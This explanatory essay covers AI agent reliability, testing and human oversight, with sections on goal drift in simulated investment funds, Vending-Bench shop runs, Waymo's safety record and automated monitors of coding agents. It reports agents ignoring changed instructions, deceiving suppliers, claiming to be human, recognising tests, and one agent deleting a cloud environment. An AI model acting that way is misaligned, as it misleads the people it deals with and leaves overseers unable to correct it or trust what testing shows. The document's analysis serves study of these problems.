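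In a further test, the agents had instructions to minimize emissions for 32 quarters as a step towards maximizing profits, and then to switch to pursuing profits directly. GPT-4o mini again went first and continued for 10 quarters after the switch was due. Of the models that then took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 quarters. The others generally invested new money correctly but failed to sell the low-emission stocks they already held. This failure is milder than adopting the wrong goal, but it still costs money.

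Menon and colleagues also rewrote the agents' instructions partway through, changing the goal from profits to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually did. This kind of failure is worrying for people who supervise agents, because a new instruction may not take effect even if the agent can read it.

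### Agents that run shops

Running a shop tests whether agents can cope when suppliers fail and customers complain. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Every model had runs in which its behaviour broke down, and these breakdowns had no clear link to whether its working memory was full. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business was closing, and later sent an email headed "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination".

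Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since released a harder version, in which a model starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as possible in a simulated year. *Vending-Bench 2*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands among the additions. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' own *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, averaged $14,428 and $9,235 respectively. The gap between the two Opus models is smaller than the $2,094 margin that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5, so it may be due to chance. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times as much as the best model.

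In the newest result, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. The model recognized the test and recalled details from the original paper, such as how the simulation sets demand for each product. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the test includes suppliers that cheat or go bankrupt.

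*AutoVend* (2026) tested five language-model agents on running a network of vending machines where every restocking visit costs money. Four of them did worse than a program that managed the stock by fixed rules. But a program like that can't negotiate with a supplier by email, which is why people want agents.

Real shops also have customers who deliberately exploit the agent. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the agent running the vending machine in Anthropic's office, mentioned earlier, at first lost money, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Futurism reports that an agent at a newspaper's office started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

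In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, with a budget of $100,000 and two human employees. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made nearly all the decisions about planning and stock, but it forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, noted that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Its founders had not expected it to make much money, and one shop, with no human-run shop to compare it with, can't show whether the agent was to blame. Forgetting its own policy is stronger evidence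 of a fault in Luna, because this can happen even when neither the policy nor the shop has changed.

### Whether broader training and larger models solve the problem

Broader training can greatly reduce goal misgeneralisation. In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues did this by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method in which the agent reached the right goal by continuing to learn in the new levels, without any information about rewards there.

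In each case, though, the researchers knew what would change or had access to the changed levels. A designer who knows that the coin might move can move it during training, but in an open environment nobody can list every coincidence in the training data that might later stop holding. Training may also need a lot of variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near one corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on its location until the area where it could appear was quite large.

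Large language models are a better argument for optimism, because their training data varies in many ways that no designer had to plan. The newer models' resistance to drift and their higher earnings from vending machines both fit this view. But the inherited drift suggests that some of this resistance depends on the earlier record being free of drift, and real agents often take over work from other agents or people. Fable 5.2's suspicions are a side effect of such broad training data, since a model trained on descriptions of tests may behave differently when it is tested.

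Models' abilities have also improved more steadily than their behaviour. Andon Labs found that all three models in its September tests deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this earlier model had behaved better but earned less than its predecessors. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next model as a step back towards those predecessors' deceptive behaviour. These models were pursuing the goal in their instructions, so the problem was more what the instructions left out than a misgeneralised goal.

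Longer tasks also offset some of the improvement. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), puts a Vending-Bench 2 run at about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests it lists. If an agent has a 0.1% chance per turn of making a mistake that it never corrects, and the mistakes are independent, it has an 84% chance of completing 175 turns without such a mistake but only a 14% chance of completing 2,000. Reducing the error rate to 0.01% per turn raises the second figure to 82%. Better models can therefore make a big difference, but if people then give them tasks ten times as long, the figure falls back to 14%.

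Solving drift would also create a new problem. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to stick to a goal over long periods currently limits the risk from deceptive agents. An agent that keeps its goal under any pressure may also be harder to correct if the goal is wrong.

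## Why testing gives limited assurance in open environments

Designers who cannot predict how a system will behave in new conditions can still test it. This works well for frequent failures. If a delivery robot fails on one trip in five, testers will notice within a day. Rare failures are much harder to rule out, because a test without any failures may have been too short.

### How long a failure-free test has to be

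Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial could be a mile of driving or a whole task, and that the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate of p would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

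n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The 95% is how often the test would catch a system that fails once in 1,000 trials, not the probability that this particular system is safe, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

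*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the US research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p = 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars cause even one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. At the 2024 rate of 1.20, reported in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), the requirement without a death falls to about 250 million miles.

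Kalra and Paddock also asked harder questions, and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
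| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The last row assumes that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The failure rate of a safer car is harder to measure precisely, because the measurement requires failures and a safer car has fewer of them. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a tester would have to observe about 96 deaths.

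*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates in the billions, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula. It also makes little difference to the 11 billion, since a tester would expect about 100 deaths over that distance. The approximation fails when cars are much safer than human drivers. If they caused 80% fewer deaths, it would give about 180 million miles, which is less than the 275 million required even with no deaths.

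### Why a good result goes out of date

The formula treats every test mile as a random sample of the cars' later driving. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) pointed out that the RAND figures hold only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers faced. Distribution shift therefore undermines testing as well as training.

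A company can cause such a shift just by expanding its service. Scanlon and colleagues describe how one company's driverless cars went from early testing in parts of San Francisco to a commercial service across the county. At first the cars drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the launch, they spent more time in dense districts, and the human crash rate where they drove was more than 30% above the average. A prediction of crashes after the launch based on the early results would have been too low, even if the cars had stayed the same.

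Changing the software creates a similar problem. A new version has not driven any miles, but engineers can carry over the old evidence if they have good reason to think the update affects only a few situations. This is easier to establish for a rule somebody wrote than for behaviour a system learned. Retraining a car to handle roadworks, for example, could also change how it responds to cyclists. A system that keeps learning after release has no fixed version to test.

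Larger fleets are only a partial solution. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove roughly 100 million miles with no human driver, judging by the total for the end of 2025 in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) and the total for June on Waymo's safety page. At that pace, the company would cover 275 million miles in about a year and a half instead of 12.5 years. But for the result to apply to a single version of the software, Waymo couldn't change the software during that time, even to fix faults it discovered.

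The human benchmark changes as well. Kalra and Paddock note that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A driverless car that was slightly safer than human drivers in one decade could be less safe than them in the next.

### How errors compound over a long task

Small error rates add up over a long task, as in the year-long vending-machine simulation. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task, if its errors are independent and any uncorrected error ruins the result. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.99% of the steps right.

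Testing steps one at a time can therefore be misleading. By the formula above, 300 steps without an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate per step is below 1%. But an agent with an error rate just below 1% would still fail most 100-step tasks. To show that fewer than 1% of tasks fail, a tester would need about 300 complete tasks without a failure, or 30,000 steps.

Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes, and this changes the result enormously:

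| Share of errors that the agent repairs | Uncorrected errors per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% |

Driving depends on correcting small errors, whether a person or the car itself is steering. A car makes many small adjustments in every mile, and if it steers slightly too far to the left, it can steer back a moment later.

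An agent can repair an error only if it notices the error in time and the damage is reversible. If a program fails to run, the agent sees an error message and can try again. If it sends a confidential file to the wrong customer, it may see no error message, and it cannot take the file back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), the work of over 100 experts, found that leading AI systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Newer models may do better.

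Errors are also rarely independent. If all of an agent's mistakes come from a few tasks it misunderstands completely, it will finish more tasks than the formula predicts. If one mistake makes the next more likely, as when an agent builds on a false assumption, it may finish fewer tasks than a low error rate on fresh steps would suggest. Testers have to run whole tasks to find out which pattern applies.

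### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars provide the strongest evidence that an autonomous system can be safe in an open environment. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study largely by Waymo employees, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. It compares the crashes with police and mileage records for human drivers, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more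 common than for human drivers.

Waymo's own figures, which use the same methods, cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had over the same distance. Because three is a small number, the size of that reduction is uncertain, but it is probably between 85% and 99%.

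Waymo could reach firm conclusions without driving billions of miles because injury crashes are much more common than deaths, and because the difference from human drivers is much larger than the 20% in Kalra and Paddock's example. Whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers remains an open question. At the national rate, human drivers would be expected to have only three or four fatal accidents in 271 million miles, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND study, but that figure was for cars that had caused no deaths, and Waymo's miles span several versions of the software and a growing list of cities.

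The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, reached a similar overall result in an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* adds that injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Results by city ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Because companies like Waymo must report even minor scrapes, the researchers had to estimate which incidents a human driver would have reported to the police.

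The average human driver may be a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or driving old cars. Insurance data partly address this concern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers in general and still 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. But there doesn't seem to be a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

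The record has other limits. The comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall and that its benchmark does not account for the time of day. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped beforehand. Waymo's cars therefore operate in open but carefully chosen environments.

We also can't infer much about other companies' cars from this record. Scanlon and colleagues found only one company, their own, that had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked for, and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times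 as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. This kind of testing can quickly rule out a bad system, even though it cannot prove that a good one is safe enough.

Waymo's success is broadly consistent with Kalra and Paddock's argument that test-driving could not demonstrate safety before release. They recommended pilot schemes, and most of the evidence for Waymo comes from carrying passengers. A company can start with a small service, count the crashes, and expand if the results are good. This is a sensible way to introduce a technology if its failures are frequent enough to count and each does limited damage.

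### The San Francisco power failure

Gradual expansion is less useful against rare events that affect every car at once. In December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. The cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo later updated the software to give the cars information about power failures so they could cross such intersections more readily.

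Millions of uneventful miles would not have revealed this problem, because it arose only when many cars needed help at the same time. A test with one car and one dead traffic light would probably have gone well. The power failure also barely shows up in injury statistics, because a stationary car can block an ambulance but seldom hurts anyone itself.

A bigger fleet in the same city doesn't provide much more evidence about events such as power failures, because a thousand cars in one power failure are closer to one trial than to a thousand. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one power failure in ten would paralyse its fleet, Waymo would need to go through 29 of them without that happening. In practice, engineers have to simulate such events, and they can simulate only the ones they think of.

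### Why tests of AI agents are harder to trust

Unlike a car, an AI agent built on a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

This undermines the calculation at the start of this section, which holds only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 tests without a failure. Normally this would show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. But if it recognizes 90% of the tests and behaves especially well in those, only the other 300 count, and they show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100 tasks. The tester also may not know which 300 they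 are. If the agent recognizes every test, the results put no limit on how often it fails in use.

Models do not always behave better when they recognize a test. Claude Fable 5.2's suspicions seem to have cost it money in the simulated shop. A model might also recognize a test and behave exactly as it would otherwise, but the tester would need other evidence to confirm this, such as records of real use.

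The problem remained in July 2026, when Casper and Mindermann (2026) summarized the views of more than 100 contributors in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They describe capabilities and behaviours that undermine human control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice", and call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested. Such a model might understate its harmful capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or conceal that its aims differ from its developers'. They add that AI companies increasingly use AI to carry out safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify the results. They also call for benchmarks that narrow the gap between measured and real-world reliability, which suggests that ordinary errors remain a concern even for models that conceal nothing.

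Companies could try to build a record for AI agents, like the one Waymo has for its cars, by releasing them gradually and counting what goes wrong. They would need to know how much work the agents had done, how often they had failed, and how often people fail at the same work. All three are harder to measure for agents than for cars. Tasks vary in difficulty much more than miles do, and a subtle mistake in a spreadsheet is usually harder to notice than a crash. Users also keep finding new things for agents to do, so a good record on last year's tasks may not apply to this year's.

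## Why human supervision weakens as systems act more on their own

Since tests cannot reveal every fault, companies often rely on people to catch the rest. Uber put an operator behind the wheel of its self-driving test cars, and some software agents pause for a person's approval before they take a risky step. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and act in time, and each of these becomes harder as the system does more on its own.

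### What being in control requires

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal that would come about anyway doesn't count, so nobody controls the sunrise. They give four requirements:

- Whoever is in control can set goals, and change them when circumstances change.
- They have a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening that keeps a process on course.
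- They have requisite variety, which means enough different responses for the disturbances they face.
- The goals of anyone or anything they delegate to are sufficiently aligned with their own.

Delegation can undermine any of these. If a truck driver steals the parcels he is supposed to deliver, he controls his own goals, but the delivery company has lost control of its deliveries. An agent that ignores a change of instructions, as some did in the investment-fund tests, leaves its owner unable to change the goal.

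This definition is broader than Scherer's, which concerned control of the AI system itself. In Chin and colleagues' sense, people can lose control without the system gaining it. For example, a company may be able to switch off its agent at any moment but have no staff left to do the agent's work. But the definition covers many ordinary failures, and Chin and colleagues accept that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time, so it is more useful for explaining how supervision fails than for showing that AI is unusual.

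### Sensing, deciding and intervening

People who operate a machine directly usually see what it does, but the supervisor of an autonomous system may see only a log, a dashboard or the system's own summary. Even an accurate summary can leave out what matters. Chin and colleagues give the example of a bus company that cuts routes based on timetable-app data that underrepresents elderly passengers. Supervisors can also check too rarely, just as a guard who passes a door every three minutes may give an intruder two and a half minutes to break in.

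A supervisor needs to predict what an intervention will do in order to decide well. Chin and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby's (1970) theorem that a good regulator must have a model of whatever it regulates. The supervisor of an autonomous system has to understand both its surroundings and the system itself, whose learned behaviour may surprise even its designers. A supervisor who has followed a task from the beginning knows why each step happened, but one who first gets an alert at step 400 has to work it out, often under time pressure.

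A supervisor can make the right decision too late. Suppose an agent takes 10 actions a minute, and its supervisor needs five minutes to notice a mistake, two to understand it and one to stop the agent. The agent will take 80 more actions in the meantime, and an agent ten times as fast would take 800. Speed was also a problem in the 2010 flash crash, when trading programs reacting to each other briefly crashed the US stock market.

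A supervisor can run out of time even when each problem is easy, as Waymo's remote staff did during the San Francisco power failure. Some actions also cannot be corrected after the fact. Chin and colleagues describe how an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote the environment of an Amazon cloud service in December 2025, causing an outage of over 13 hours.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

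In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, which limits what any controller can achieve with a given number of responses. Suppose a keeper wants the water level in a tank to vary as little as possible. Each day, rain raises the level by a whole number of centimetres from 1 to 8, and the keeper can either do nothing or open a drain that lowers it by 4 centimetres.

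| Rain raises the water by | Change if the keeper does nothing | Change if the keeper opens the drain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| 2 cm | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 3 cm | +3 | −1 | +3 |
| 4 cm | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| 5 cm | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 cm | +6 | +2 | +2 |
| 7 cm | +7 | +3 | +3 |
| 8 cm | +8 | +4 | +4 |

The keeper can reduce eight possible outcomes to four, but no further. With the drain shut, every amount of rain leads to a different level, and the same is true with the drain open. Any given level can therefore come about in at most two ways, once for each response. In general, with D disturbances and R responses,

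number of outcomes ≥ D / R

which is 8 / 2 = 4 here. A drain with four settings (0, 2, 4 and 6 centimetres) would reduce the outcomes to two, and eight settings would let the keeper hold the level constant. The bound is also optimistic, because it takes for granted that the keeper always knows how much rain has fallen and never picks the wrong response.

A supervisor needs more responses in a more complex environment because it contains more disturbances. Each additional yes-or-no feature that matters can double the number of situations, as it did for the delivery robot, and the supervisor then needs twice as many responses to keep outcomes as steady as before. A user who can only approve or reject an agent's next step has two responses. Rewriting the agent's instructions gives the user many more, but it takes time and an understanding of the problem.

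Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a controller can do and what it will do. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard but still fail in one because someone has set it never to run at full power. An emergency stop likewise adds little if the operator is afraid to use it because every stoppage costs money.

The bound depends on the assumption that, for any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes, which is often false in practice. If the tank had an overflow pipe that let out anything above 2 centimetres, the change would always be +1 or +2, and the keeper wouldn't have to do anything. If up to k disturbances can lead to the same outcome under the same response, the bound falls to D / (kR). Supervisors can therefore manage with few responses if engineers design the surroundings to absorb most disturbances. For example, restoring a backup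 undoes many different mistakes in the same way.

An autonomous system also responds to events on its own, which is a large part of why people use one. A driverless car deals with most of what happens on the road before a supervisor would notice it. The supervisor gets only the situations that the car handles badly, which are often the hardest.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in automated industrial processes. Once a machine does the routine work, the operator has to monitor it and take over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilize the process and mental skill to diagnose the fault, but the operator no longer gets the practice that builds these skills. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while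 inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. A formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner.

Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes two more of her points. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave someone to do whatever they could not work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support. If an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job calls for unusual actions and more skill than before. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about her paper, compares this to a programmers' saying that debugging is twice as hard as writing code, so people who write the cleverest code they can are by definition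 not clever enough to debug it.

More recent studies of AI cited by Chin and colleagues support the point about lost skill. Doctors who continuously used AI during endoscopies became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In randomized trials, researchers gave people an AI assistant to help with problems, then withdrew it without warning. On fractions, people who lost the assistant solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. Those who lost it also gave up on more problems, so some of the difference may reflect less persistence rather than less skill.

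Supervisors need to keep their skills because they are there in case the machine fails. Losing a skill is harmless if nobody will need it again. For example, Chin and colleagues note that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but matches have made everyone better at lighting fires.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point, and Rane noted that the car's software did not account for jaywalking. An operator sat in the driver's seat so that she could take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video.

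| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
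| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, again stationary | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and holds back its braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
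| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Begins to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds, but it discarded her earlier movements each time it reclassified her, so it never correctly predicted her path.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. If the maximum braking the software allowed could not prevent a crash, the system would not brake hard to make the impact less severe. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The design therefore left the most urgent situations to an operator who otherwise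 had very little to do.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone. It concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision if she had been paying attention. The NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. It blamed Uber for overseeing its operators ineffectively and for having no adequate measures against complacency.

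The rest of the drive fits this account. The operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds, and nothing happened. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. When the system warned her earlier in the trip that it was disengaging, she took control within three seconds. She seems to have been able to respond to a clear alarm but not to keep watching without one.

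### How people supervise software agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and that the constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure alone doesn't prove this, since careful users would accept just as many if 93% of requests were harmless. A better measure would be how many harmful requests users accept, which Anthropic does not report. Still, attention would understandably fade if harmful requests were rare. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a user who got 50 a day would see a harmful one about every 20 days.

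Many users stop approving individual steps. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to over 40% as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns rather than 5%. Over three months, the longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

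The summary presents this as a change in how users supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, gave the change less weight, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that approving each action is the default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting a setting to suit themselves. None of these figures measures whether people interrupt the agent at the right moments. A user who watches instead of approving may also see a harmful action only after it has happened, which is tolerable for a change to a draft but not for a deleted database.

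People don't always review finished work either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 code changes by AI agents that established software projects accepted in May and early June 2026. For 44.3% of the changes, no human reviewer was recorded on GitHub, the site where the projects keep their code. For changes by OpenAI's Codex, the median time from proposal to acceptance was 11 minutes. The sample is small, someone may have read the code before submitting it, and there are no figures for changes written by people to compare with.

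### How people hand over control without deciding to

Passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising control over AI systems, can result from a series of decisions that each make sense. Suppose a company pays $1 per task to have someone review an agent's work, the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, and each mistake costs the company $1,000. If the agent makes a mistake in one task in 100, review saves an average of 0.9 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $9 per task, well above its $1 cost. If a better agent makes a mistake in only one task in 2,000, review saves an average of 45 cents per task, less than it costs, and the company has a good reason to stop reviewing.

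So far, nobody is worse off. One mistake in 1,000 tasks got past the reviewer before, and now one task in 2,000 goes wrong without any review. But the calculation leaves out several things:

- Other people may bear some of the cost. If each mistake also costs them $10,000, review is still worth almost $5 per task, but the company has no financial reason to pay for it.
- The reviewers also knew how to do the work. Once they have left, the company may be unable to manage without the agent.
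- Mistakes may all happen at once. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces, so one faulty update could affect many businesses on the same day.

Competition makes it harder for a company to keep reviewing its system's work, because a rival that stops reviewing can charge less and deliver sooner. Chin and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which automation raises expectations about how quickly work should be done, and people need more automation to keep up. Trust also weakens review inside a company, because every month without a serious mistake makes the reviewer seem less necessary.

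Kulveit and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Chin and colleagues, apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that as AI takes over more of the work, economies, cultures and states could gradually stop serving human preferences, until people can no longer meaningfully influence what happens. This could occur without any single system seizing power. The argument is much more speculative than the evidence about individual supervisors because it depends on how entire institutions would respond over many years.

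Companies can also reverse a decision to delegate work to AI. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that AI assistants handled two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. Competition can discourage excessive delegation as well as encourage it. But Klarna could still find people who knew how to do the work. Reversing the decision would probably be much harder if a whole industry had relied on AI for a decade.

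### How supervision can improve

People can supervise fewer individual steps without necessarily losing control. Chin and colleagues compare a supervisor to a shepherd, who controls a flock with the help of a dog without directing every sheep. A manager who approved every email would have no time to notice that the department was working on the wrong project. Removing the person from moment-to-moment control also need not cause more harm, since Waymo's record suggests that a car with nobody at the wheel can be safer than an average human driver. The arrangement in Tempe was especially awkward because it relied on the operator's constant attention while giving them almost nothing to do.

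Better tools can address some of the failures in the control loop. The operator's quick response to the earlier alarm suggests that an alert several seconds before the crash might have prevented it. Uber later enabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving. It also changed its software to brake as hard as allowed even when braking could only make a crash less severe. People supervising software agents will probably pay closer attention if a tool shows them only the few irreversible steps in a long task than if it requests approval for every step.

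Automated monitors can check far more actions than a person can, and boredom doesn't affect them. Anthropic built one that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledges that using the monitor is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The programmer and AI blogger Willison nevertheless considers it better than constantly asking people to approve actions, which he thinks clearly won't make them behave safely. He is probably right about most users, but people who rely on a monitor also have to supervise it, with even less practice at spotting mistakes.

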